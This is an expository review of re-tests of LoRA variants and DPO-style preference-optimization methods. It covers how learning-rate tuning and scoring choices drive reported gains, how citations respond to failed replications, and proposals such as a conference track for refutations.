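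In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) checked how 64 papers had tested LoRA variants. Forty-six used a fixed learning rate. Only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank, which determines the size of the matrices LoRA adds.

Lee and colleagues compared plain LoRA with nine variants, tuning the learning rate separately for each. With the smallest of their four models, the ten methods' best mathematics scores were within 0.84 points of one another. They tested four of the variants on larger models, with up to 13 billion parameters, and found gaps of at most 1.81 points at the main rank setting.

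Their average mathematics scores for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, at a batch size of 64 show how a fixed learning rate can produce almost any result.

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% | +4.6 |
| 0.000063 | 13.2% | 18.1% | +4.9 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% | +3.1 |
| 0.00036 | 19.7% | 20.6% | +0.9 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.1% | −1.4 |
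| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% | −4.3 |

PiSSA and LoRA differ by 0.2 points when each is run at its best learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.000063, PiSSA beats LoRA by almost five points, and at 0.0011 it loses by more than four, so someone who tested both methods at only one of these rates could honestly report that either one was better, depending on the rate they picked.

He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, found much the same with 20 variants and eight learning rates. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems and tested it on GSM8K. At the lowest learning rate, the LoRA-GA variant scored 64.1% and plain LoRA 52.8%. At a rate 100 times higher, plain LoRA scored 75.5%, and the best variant beat it by 0.08 points, or one GSM8K problem.

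The study by He and colleagues used only one seed, so small differences in its results could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues averaged three runs and found that PiSSA trailed plain LoRA by up to 1.7 points at low ranks and led by about 0.3 at the highest. They also mention LoRA-One as an exception, because its paper still reported a gain of about 2% after thorough tuning of the learning rate. Some variants may have other advantages, such as preserving more of the model's existing knowledge.

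### Why variants need different learning rates

The best learning rate depends on how sharply the loss curves. With a single weight θ and a loss of ½λθ², the curvature is λ and the best value of θ is 0. Each training step moves θ against the slope, which is λθ, by an amount set by the learning rate η:

new θ = θ − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ)θ

If λ is 10, a learning rate of 0.1 brings θ to 0 in one step. A rate of 0.01 removes only a tenth of the remaining distance each step, and a rate of 0.25 overshoots, so the magnitude of θ grows by half each step. The ideal rate is 1/λ, and training diverges at any rate above 2/λ. A method that starts where the loss curves ten times as sharply therefore needs a learning rate about ten times lower.

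Lee and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss at the start of training for several variants. PiSSA's curvature was roughly ten times that of plain LoRA, and its best learning rate was ten times lower, as the formula predicts. For LoRA-GA and another variant, OLoRA, the curvature was up to 100 times higher, but the best learning rate was only about 18 times lower. The simple formula correctly predicts the direction of the change but not always its size, which is unsurprising because the model has millions of trainable weights and the loss changes shape during training.

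He and colleagues offer a related explanation. Plain LoRA adds the product of two matrices to the model's weights, and one of the matrices starts at zero. Each matrix's gradient is multiplied by the other matrix, so at first the nonzero matrix receives no gradient. LoRA-GA starts with gradients about 100 times larger. This matters a lot at a low learning rate, but a higher rate makes up for plain LoRA's slow start.

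Older language-processing research had the same problem. Lee and colleagues cite a re-test by Melis and colleagues of the LSTM, a type of network common before current language models. Melis and colleagues found that two published improvements to the LSTM owed their gains to better tuning, and that the standard version did best once it was tuned as well.

### SimPO's win at 7 billion parameters

The LoRA results raise doubts about Li's finding that SimPO becomes the best method in larger models. Li trained the 7-billion-parameter models with LoRA at a learning rate of 0.000001, the same rate at which He and colleagues found that plain LoRA learned poorly. Supervised fine-tuning improved Li's model by only 0.6 points, as one would expect if the learning rate was too low. SimPO may have performed best because its target was unreachable, so it kept changing the model after the other methods'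 updates had shrunk.

Li tested whether LoRA could explain the result by comparing it with full fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters, and the two gave similar scores. This is evidence against the learning-rate explanation. However, SimPO got exactly 91 of 1,319 problems right with both types of training. That could be a coincidence, but it would be worth checking that the two runs really differed.

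SimPO's lead also depends on how Li scored the answers. Strict matching accepts an answer only if it is in the expected format, while flexible matching extracts a number from text in any format.

| Method at 7 billion parameters | Strict matching | Flexible matching |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.4% | 80.3% |

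With flexible matching, DPO comes first and SimPO fourth. Flexible matching isn't necessarily fairer, since it can pick up the wrong number if a model keeps writing after its answer. But a method that ranks first on one measure and second to last on the other hasn't clearly become better at mathematics. Li attributes the reversal largely to formatting. Li did not repeat the 7-billion-parameter runs after fixing the seeds, so SimPO's two-point lead over DPO effectively comes from one run of each.

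### Eight methods with separate tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, came closer to a controlled re-test of preference methods. They compared DPO with seven alternatives and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. The models were Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and the tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and following general instructions.

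GPT-4o judged summaries from seven of the eight methods better than the reference summaries in 90.2% to 92.6% of comparisons, and those from the eighth, ASFT, in 87.2%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, DPO's rate was 91.2% and SimPO's was 91.6%. SimPO therefore does not collapse in every small model, although it did in Li's smaller models.

Differences between the methods appeared with the 8-billion-parameter model. Gorbatovski and colleagues trace them to whether a loss is pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise loss, such as DPO's, depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. A pointwise loss pushes the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down separately, even when the gap is already wide. They suggest that this wastes some of the model's capacity, which matters most on tasks that are moderately difficult for the model.

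All four pairwise methods scored higher than all four pointwise ones on instruction following. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight methods score highest, so this split would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time. The same split appeared with Mistral 7B, which makes chance less likely, though the reason for the split is more speculative.

Gorbatovski and colleagues report that, after tuning, every method did about as well as DPO or worse. On ArenaHard, a test of difficult instructions, the 8-billion-parameter model won 21.5% of comparisons when trained with SimPO and 19.0% when trained with DPO. Each figure is uncertain by about two points either way, so "about as well" is a reasonable description, but SimPO could still have a small advantage.

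They also changed ORPO before comparing it. The original, which has a single training stage and no β, won 14.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, another test of instruction following. With supervised fine-tuning as a separate first stage, ORPO won 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%. Their later tests also gave ORPO a β. The finding that ORPO matches DPO therefore applies to a modified ORPO, and the published version may do considerably worse.

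### Where the re-tests disagree

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a smaller comparison in an appendix to *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*. Before developing their own method, they tried DPO and four variants on two tasks, both writing Amazon reviews in a particular customer's style. They found no consistent improvement over DPO and used DPO for the rest of their work. The table compares their results for film and television reviews with those of the two larger studies.

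| Method | Li: GSM8K, 1.5 billion parameters | Gorbatovski and colleagues: ArenaHard, 8 billion | Jin and colleagues: word overlap with real reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.8% | 19.0% | 0.355 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 19.1% | 0.252 |
| ORPO | 53.9% | 20.9% (modified) | 0.345 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 21.5% | not tested |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2% | 15.2% | not tested |
| KTO | 50.5% | not tested | 0.352 |

IPO beat DPO in one study, tied with it in another and did far worse in the third. SimPO came last in Li's test and first on ArenaHard. Cal-DPO, a pointwise method, did better than DPO in one study and clearly worse in the other.

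Some of these reversals could be real, since the tasks and models differ, but tuning is an equally plausible explanation. Jin and colleagues call their comparison preliminary and do not describe tuning the variants. A method that matched or beat DPO elsewhere would be unlikely to do this badly with suitable settings. Gorbatovski and colleagues' results deserve the most weight on which method performs best when well tuned, because they searched properly for good settings for each one. They did not train on Li's task, though, so their study can't show whether ORPO's four-point lead on GSM8K is real.

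None of the three studies found a variant that reliably beats DPO. Their agreement is more convincing than any single ranking because the studies have different weaknesses.

### PPO, GRPO and understated baselines

The earlier debate was about whether DPO matches PPO, and later studies often favoured PPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu et al., 2024) compared the two, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) separated the effects of the data, the training procedure and the loss. Li criticizes both for covering only two or three algorithms. This limits their use for choosing among 20 variants, but not for checking whether the DPO paper was right about PPO.

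Later comparisons were broader. Spangher and colleagues tested 17 algorithms in about 3,500 runs for *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (2025), although Li notes that they used only one model size. In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested DPO and its variants on 13 benchmarks. The methods helped with mathematical problems but offered little on complex reasoning, and they often came close to their best results with only part of the training data. Li objects that the study did not repeat runs with different seeds, and Gorbatovski and colleagues object that it kept β fixed. Both objections apply mainly to the ranking of methods, because the finding about training data depends less on small differences between variants.

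In one of Li's tests, at 1.5 billion parameters, the version of GRPO closest to the original scored 58.0% on GSM8K, compared with 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning and 49.1% for DPO. It took about six times as long as supervised fine-tuning and used two GPUs instead of one. On MATH, it scored 26.6%, almost the same as DPO's 26.5%. Two modified versions of GRPO did much worse on GSM8K, and one of them, CISPO, dropped to 5.2%, far below the untrained model's 31.2%. An unsuitable setting or a software fault is a more likely explanation for such a low score than a useless method.

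Li did not run GRPO on the two larger models and reports no results for PPO, although the software includes PPO. The comparison therefore does not show whether GRPO beats PPO, the method GRPO was meant to simplify.

In 2025, Chandak and colleagues re-examined seven papers that reported better reasoning after reinforcement learning. They could not confirm the gains, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026), because the papers' scores for the original models were well below those reported elsewhere. If a model really scores 68% before training but a paper reports 60%, a final score of 70% looks like a ten-point gain when the real gain is two points.

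Such mistakes can happen without dishonesty. A different prompt, a limit on answer length or a program that fails to recognise correct answers can all lower a baseline. For example, before further training, Li's 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% with strict matching and 62.9% with flexible matching, because it usually didn't follow the expected format. After supervised fine-tuning, it scored 18.0% and 44.3%, so training raised the strict score by about seven points but lowered the flexible score by almost 19.

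### Methods that share an objective

Some variants may perform alike because they are the same method in different notation. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) presents a procedure called Opal to check for this. Opal breaks a preference loss into a few operations: adding a term for each answer, multiplying by a weight for each prompt, and applying a function that preserves order. It then rearranges these into a standard form, and two methods with the same standard form have the same objective.

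SPPO's derivation uses game theory and treats training as a contest between two players, while DPO's starts from reward models. Gaikwad writes out the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores for each method and shows that the terms are the same in a different order.

Gaikwad examined 33 methods. Ten of them, including DPO, SPPO and conservative DPO, share DPO's form. Another 15 reduce to 13 other forms. The remaining eight don't reduce at all, but for three of them, including PPO, this is only because the procedure is limited to methods that compare whole answers in pairs.

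GRPO doesn't reduce because an answer's advantage depends on the rest of its group. In Gaikwad's example, two answers have rewards of 1.0 and 0.6. If they are the only answers in the group, their advantages are +1 and −1, a gap of 2. Adding answers with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2 shrinks the gap to about 0.9. In DPO, the gap between two answers never depends on the other answers.

Researchers disagree about how to describe the relationship between GRPO and DPO. Li cites *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO* (2025), by Wu and colleagues, as showing that the two are theoretically equivalent. Gaikwad cites the same paper as identifying something that makes GRPO behave differently. Readers who each saw only one of these citations could come away with opposite impressions.

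Methods that share an objective can still produce different results. Gaikwad points out that equivalent methods can have gradients of different sizes and end up with different weights. In Li's test, SPPO scored almost three points higher than DPO, though that difference could also be due to chance. ORPO and SimPO also share a form, but they ranked first and last.

ORPO and SimPO show how loose the equivalence can be. If ORPO also averages over length, as Gorbatovski and colleagues define it, both methods give the higher score to the answer with the higher average probability per token, but by different amounts. For average probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, SimPO's gap before multiplying by β is ln(0.5 / 0.25) ≈ 0.69. ORPO uses odds, which are 1 and 1/3, so its gap is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The methods also differ in that ORPO has a supervised fine-tuning term and SimPO has γ.

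Gaikwad's result is most useful for judging new claims. If a paper reports that SPPO beats DPO, readers should look for differences in the data, the settings or the number of runs, because a better objective is unlikely to be the reason.

### Where to find re-tests

| Re-test | What it covers | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | DPO and PPO | ICML 2024 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Eight preference methods | Preprint in 2025, ICML in 2026 |
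| Saeidi and colleagues | DPO and its variants | Student Research Workshop at ACL 2025 |
| Spangher and colleagues | 17 algorithms | Industry track at EMNLP 2025 |
| Chandak and colleagues | Seven claims about reinforcement learning | Blog post, 2025 |
| *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* | DPO variants | Part of a survey, 2025 |
| Li | 20 versions of DPO, and GRPO | Preprint, 2026 |
| Lee and colleagues | Nine LoRA variants | Preprint, 2026 |
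| He and colleagues | 20 LoRA variants | Preprint, 2026 |
| Jin and colleagues | Four DPO variants | Appendix to a paper on another method, 2026 |

Only two of these ten are in ACL proceedings, and neither is in a main track or Findings. Someone who searched the ACL Anthology for re-tests of DPO would miss most of them.

A search of titles and abstracts in a larger database would find more, but not the appendix by Jin and colleagues, because their abstract is about choosing preference pairs. A search for sentences that cite the Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) paper, from 2024, would also miss their test of CPO, because they mistakenly cite a 2017 paper by Achiam and colleagues instead.

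Li's preprint is even harder to find this way. It tests 20 versions of DPO, but its reference list includes the original papers for only five of them: DPO, IPO, SimPO, KTO and ORPO. Someone who read every paper citing the DPOP or SPPO papers could still miss Li's tests of those methods. A full-text search for the methods' names would find such re-tests if it included tables and appendices, but finding re-tests published on blogs would take a separate search.

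## Whether later citations respond to failed re-tests

A re-test can improve the literature only if other researchers notice it. Correction is a change in how people cite or use a claim after contrary evidence appears. If a re-test finds that SimPO doesn't beat DPO, correction might mean that fewer teams train with SimPO, or that teams keep using it but stop writing that it is better than DPO. Citation counts could reflect a drop in use but not a change in what teams write about SimPO.

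Methods also lose users because newer ones arrive. Trišović estimated that scientists' use of language models released in 2023 peaked about a year and a half after release. If alignment methods age as quickly, a re-test published a year or two after a method will often come just before a decline that would have happened anyway. Measuring the effect of a failed re-test therefore requires estimating how people would have cited the method without it.

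### Reproducible papers in machine learning

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, describes his attempts to implement the methods in 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. He wrote his own code without looking at the authors'. He generally counted a paper as reproduced if he could confirm at least 75% of its claims, with some leeway on exact numbers. For example, if a paper claimed a 700-fold speedup, a 300-fold speedup was close enough. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%. Neither the venue nor the type of venue predicted success.

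A failure in this study doesn't mean the paper was wrong. Raff rarely suspected false results and mostly blamed unclear notation, missing steps or missing settings. He sent questions about 50 papers to their authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the 24 whose authors didn't.

Three years later, Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, compared these results with the papers' yearly citations. The papers he had reproduced received citations at a higher rate than the others. He also analysed replications from other fields and found a similar pattern in medicine, but no clear relationship in economics, psychology or general social science.

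The machine learning result depends on one person's skills and interests. Raff chose many of the papers because he wanted their algorithms for a software library he was writing. Some described well-known methods that he could also learn from lecture notes. Popularity may have made these papers easier to reproduce, which would create the same pattern even if researchers paid no attention to reproducibility.

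The study also can't show whether researchers cite a paper differently after a re-test fails. Raff withheld the papers' titles when he released his results in 2019, so other researchers didn't know which papers' re-tests had failed. He feared that people would treat his failures as proof that the papers were wrong.

### The opposite result in other sciences

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, studied 80 papers from leading psychology, economics and general science journals. Three large projects had repeated an experiment from each paper. Half of the replications failed, meaning they did not find a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. The papers that failed to replicate had about 16 more citations a year than those that replicated, and the gap did not change noticeably after the projects published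 their results.

Raff disputes this finding. His main statistical objection is that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of citation counts equals their mean. In their data, the mean was 438 and the variance was 504,639. This difference is a serious problem for ordinary standard errors, but Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's main analysis of total citations used robust standard errors, which allow for the extra variation.

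Raff also couldn't work out why their analysis had 80 papers when the data contained 139. Their methods section seems to explain the difference. They used only the 41 psychology replications whose results experts had bet on in advance, plus 18 from economics and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*, for a total of 80. Using all 100 psychology replications would bring the total to 139.

The extra papers matter because the citation gap was small and not significant in psychology alone. But Serra-Garcia and Gneezy report similar overall results when they add nearly all of these papers, so the choice of papers probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Raff's model also estimated the relationship separately for each field. There were only 18 economics papers, so finding no relationship may just mean there was too little data to detect one.

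Differences in how the papers were selected could explain why machine learning showed the opposite pattern. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers at top journals accept less reliable results when the results are more interesting. If a paper can be accepted for being either very interesting or very solid, the less solid papers in the journal will tend to be the more interesting ones, even if the two qualities are unrelated among all submissions. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had no data on rejected papers, so they couldn't test this. Raff picked his machine learning papers from a wide range of venues according to his own interests, so this selection would have affected his sample less.

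### Citations before and after a failed replication

Studies that follow citations over time come closer to measuring correction. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister, 2021) and *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) use the large psychology project that supplied 41 of the 80 papers above. *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?* (Coupé and Reed, 2022) covers economics. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) includes more failed replications than any of the earlier studies.

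| Study | Papers | Main comparison | Citations after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy | 80 from several fields | Papers that replicated | No clear change in the gap |
| Schafmeister | 95 replications in psychology | Replicated papers and other contrast groups | Little evidence of a change |
| von Hippel | 98 in psychology | Papers that replicated | 5% to 9% lower, not significant |
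| Coupé and Reed | 204 in economics before matching | Papers with similar citation histories | No clear penalty |
| Clark and colleagues | 228 failures in psychology | The same papers before the failure | 14% lower |

These results conflict less than they seem to. A study that finds no significant change may be too small to detect one, and von Hippel's estimate isn't far from 14%. Clark and colleagues calculated that their method needed about 100 failed papers for a good chance of detecting an immediate drop, while Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had 40.

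For their 14% estimate, Clark and colleagues modelled how citations normally change as a paper ages, but they had no comparison group of papers without failed replications. Many of the failures appeared while psychologists were becoming more sceptical of small studies in general, so similar papers that nobody tried to replicate may also have lost citations. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

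In the main model, the drop is about 14% at first and deepens by roughly 9% with each further year. The average drop over the years after a failure should therefore be larger than 14%, so the published figure may also include earlier years.

Coupé and Reed have the better comparison group. They started with 112,000 possible matches and looked for papers with almost the same number of citations in each year before the replication. They measured how close each match was by adding up the absolute yearly differences. For a paper with 2, 5 and 8 citations in three successive years, a paper with 2, 6 and 7 differs by 2, while one with 1, 4 and 10 differs by 4. The first is the closer match, although all three papers have 15 citations in total.

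They then compared papers that failed to replicate with papers whose replications succeeded or had mixed results, measuring each against its own matches. This matters because a replication can draw attention to the original paper, so a failed one could reduce trust in the paper while also introducing it to new readers. In the more reliable estimates, papers in their sample gained 0.5 to 2 citations a year relative to their matches after replication.

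The strictest version of the matching kept only 74 of the 204 papers, and their median number of earlier citations was 6, compared with 23 for the full set. The result therefore applies mostly to rarely cited papers, whereas the alignment methods people re-test are often famous.

### Whether authors mention the failure

Von Hippel found that less than 3% of the articles citing the original studies also cited the replication. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that 12% of later citations of papers that had failed to replicate acknowledged the failure or at least mentioned mixed evidence. Their figure may be higher partly because they also counted acknowledgements of failures in other studies.

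Prominent replications get somewhat more attention. In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) examined five well-known psychology papers whose claims had failed in much larger experiments. Among articles citing a 1988 paper on whether facial expressions influence emotions, the share that also cited the failed replication rose from 13% to 41%. For a 1998 paper on whether self-control runs out with use, the share stayed near 20%. The same replication was cited by at least 88% of articles citing a 2014 paper whose experiment the replicators had adapted, so awareness of a single replication can vary greatly.

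Hardwicke and colleagues also examined how citing authors described the original results. Favourable citations of the paper on facial expressions fell from 88% to 78%, and unfavourable ones rose from none to 7%. Favourable citations of the paper on self-control barely changed, from 79% to 77%.

Citing a paper favourably after a failed replication can be reasonable, since the replication may be flawed. Sixty articles cited the original paper favourably while also citing its replication, and 31 of them gave reasons, mostly differences in method. An author could reasonably defend SimPO in the same way, because Li's re-test used settings that probably disadvantaged it.

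Retractions seem to have a much larger effect. Coupé and Reed cite a study of biomedical papers in which retracted papers received 65% fewer citations a year than similar papers. A retraction appears with the original paper and carries the journal's authority, while a re-test of DPO is usually a separate preprint. Retracted papers also tend to have more serious problems, so publicizing failed re-tests better might not reduce citations as much.

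### Measuring correction for alignment methods

The before-and-after design would work for alignment methods with a few changes:

1. **Date the re-test.** Use the first public version, since people can respond to a preprint long before a conference publishes it. Leave out the next quarter or two, when many of the papers coming out will already have been written.
2. **Match comparison methods.** Choose methods of the same type and similar age, with similar use in each quarter before the re-test, that nobody re-tested during the period.
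3. **Compare the change in use.** Count papers that train their own models with each method, and keep baselines and background mentions separate.
4. **Read the claims.** Check whether authors who still cite the method mention the re-test or describe the original result more cautiously.

Suppose a method's citations fall from 40 to 30 per quarter after a failed re-test, while citations of the comparison methods fall from 50 to 40.

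re-tested method: 30 / 40 = 0.75

comparison methods: 40 / 50 = 0.80

relative change: 0.75 / 0.80 ≈ 0.94

Citations of the method have fallen by 25%, but by only about 6% relative to the comparison methods. The rest of the decline looks like the usual drop as methods age.

Subtracting gives a difference of zero instead, because both groups lost ten citations. Ratios make more sense if methods tend to lose a similar percentage of their citations as they age. Researchers should choose between the two before they see the results.

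Total citations can also hide what happened to use. Here are the same invented figures, divided by citation function:

| Citations per quarter | Re-tested method | Comparison methods | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 12 to 5 | 15 to 12 | −48% |
| Everything else | 28 to 25 | 35 to 28 | +12% |
| Total | 40 to 30 | 50 to 40 | −6% |

Use of the method has roughly halved relative to the comparison methods, but other mentions have held up better than expected, perhaps because the re-test started a debate. Total citations therefore show almost no effect.

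One quarter of data on either side would be far too little. If citations arrive independently, the standard error of the logarithm of the relative change in total citations is:

√(1/40 + 1/30 + 1/50 + 1/40) ≈ 0.32

The 95% confidence interval then runs from a 50% fall to a 76% rise. Researchers would need about 200 times as many citations to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 6%. A 50% fall in use would be much easier to detect, but would still take more than the five uses in the table.

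### What could go wrong

Researchers have few re-tests to study, and these often cover the same methods. Li's re-test covers 20 versions of DPO, which leaves few well-known variants for a comparison group. Researchers could instead compare variants that did badly with variants that did well in the same re-test, much as Coupé and Reed compared failed replications with the rest. But re-tests can produce conflicting results, as they did for SimPO, so researchers would have to decide which result counts before looking at the citations.

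Many authors may never see a re-test, particularly one like Li's that doesn't cite the original papers for most of the methods it covers. If use of a method doesn't change after a failed re-test, researchers may have found the evidence unconvincing, or they may not have known about it. Counting explicit disputes wouldn't show which, partly because they are rare, at 1.5% of the links in SciTraj.

A new method can also arrive at the same time as a re-test. Gorbatovski and colleagues released their re-test in 2025, as GRPO was spreading after the release of R1. Teams that gave up DPO variants for GRPO could look as though they were responding to the re-test. Using other DPO variants as the comparison group would help, but only if teams left all the variants for GRPO at about the same rate.

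Researchers may also re-test methods at the peak of their popularity, when use is likely to fall whatever the re-test finds. Matching methods on their use in a single quarter would not address this problem, but matching on several quarters would reduce it.

### A proposed track for refutations

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that machine learning conferences should have a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Reviewers have only a few weeks to assess a paper, and finding a serious flaw often takes longer. Conferences usually cannot force a retraction or attach a correction after publication. Critics are left to post on blogs or social media, where nobody referees the dispute and an author can wait for attention to fade.

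They give several examples of errors that were hard to correct. One researcher found that a new optimizer had beaten a standard one only because the standard one was badly tuned. He posted the finding on Twitter but never wrote a paper, because he thought the field wouldn't value it. The paper that introduced Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations, although its second author has said publicly that the first author's results weren't reproducible.

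One example comes from alignment. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, an influential OpenAI paper on RLHF, gave a formula for best-of-*n* sampling, in which a model writes *n* answers and a reward model picks the best one. The formula measures how far the chosen answers drift from what the model would normally write:

drift = ln *n* − (*n* − 1) / *n*

For 128 answers, the formula gives a drift of about 3.86. Later researchers showed that this is only an upper limit, and the true drift can be much lower. For example, if a model always wrote the same answer, choosing among 128 copies would cause no drift. Other teams had already used the formula to study what happens when developers optimize too hard against a reward model. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had checked how the error affected those results.

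Under their proposal, conferences would link each critique to the paper it criticizes and invite that paper's authors to take part in the review. Reviewers would judge whether the critique was rigorous, addressed a central claim, helped future research and changed what the field believes. They point out that NeurIPS created a separate track for datasets and benchmarks because its main track gave researchers too little reason to work on them.

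### The min-p dispute

Their sample submission, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), critiques min-p, a text-sampling method. Min-p isn't an alignment technique, because sampling happens after training, but the dispute is about the same kind of claim.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a sampler decides which tokens to choose from. Min-p is a sampler that removes tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the cut-off is 5% when the top token has a probability of 50%, and 1% when it has 10%. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, claimed that min-p improves both the quality and the diversity of the text. The paper was among the highest-scoring submissions to ICLR 2025, which selected it for a talk.

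The critique began when a Stanford PhD student tried to improve on min-p. According to a blog post by Schaeffer (2025) with the same title as the critique, the student felt after three months that all samplers were about equally good and that selective reporting could make any of them look best.

The critics tried many more settings on the original benchmarks and found that min-p had no advantage once they accounted for the number of settings tried for each method. They also found that the original paper reported scores inconsistently in tests that used a language model as the judge. Where two scores were possible, it gave the higher for min-p and the lower for top-p, a rival sampler.

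The min-p team responded with a new human evaluation that used a different task, scoring guide and version of the sampler. The critics say it still shows no improvement over other samplers, but that is one side's account, and the changed task and scoring guide make the new evaluation hard to compare with the first. The response does show that a critique can prompt authors to collect more evidence without a special track.

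Correcting the paper might do little to change how people use min-p. Baker had shared the method with hobbyists before the paper came out, and Nguyen and colleagues credit this early sharing for the method's rapid adoption. Many users may never have relied on the paper's experiments, so citations to it would be a poor measure of whether those users changed their minds.

### Objections to the track

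Schaeffer and colleagues respond to the objection that main tracks already publish important critiques. They agree, but say that reviewers are often indifferent to the paper under criticism, and that some have ties to its authors. They also discuss other outlets, such as the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which welcomes reproducibility studies. They think these have less visibility than the main conferences or focus too narrowly on whether results can be reproduced.

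The second objection is that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions. The third is that critiques can be wrong. The paper describes a real case in which critics of a defence against adversarial attacks found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. Requiring strong evidence and hearing from the original authors should help with both problems, but it would add to the work of reviewers, who are already in short supply.

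The criteria could also create a new bias. If reviewers reward critiques that overturn widely held beliefs, a careful re-test that confirms a claim will have little chance of acceptance. A track that accepted re-tests regardless of outcome would give a fairer picture, especially if reviewers approved the experimental plan before anyone saw the results.

It is unclear whether any major conference had adopted the proposal by late 2026.

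### What ACL Rolling Review offers instead

ACL Rolling Review accepts reproduction studies and negative results but puts them through the same process as papers on new methods. Few of the re-tests in the previous section appeared in ACL proceedings, possibly because reviewers rejected them or authors sent them elsewhere.

Its main safeguard is the checklist on which authors state, before review, whether they report details such as model size, computing budget, how they searched for settings, and whether each result comes from one run or several. Raff was more likely to reproduce papers that specified their settings, which is some evidence that such details help, although those papers may also have been prepared more carefully in other ways.

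The checklist wouldn't have prevented the main problem with LoRA variants, because an author can accurately report a fixed learning rate and still make an unfair comparison. A more useful question would be whether the authors tuned the baseline as thoroughly as their own method.

A checklist also can't correct a paper after publication. von Hippel recommends requiring authors to cite replications alongside the original findings, and making replications more prominent in databases and search engines. The ACL Anthology could similarly list known re-tests on the page of the paper that introduced a method. The DPO paper appeared at NeurIPS, so links to its re-tests would have to go somewhere else.
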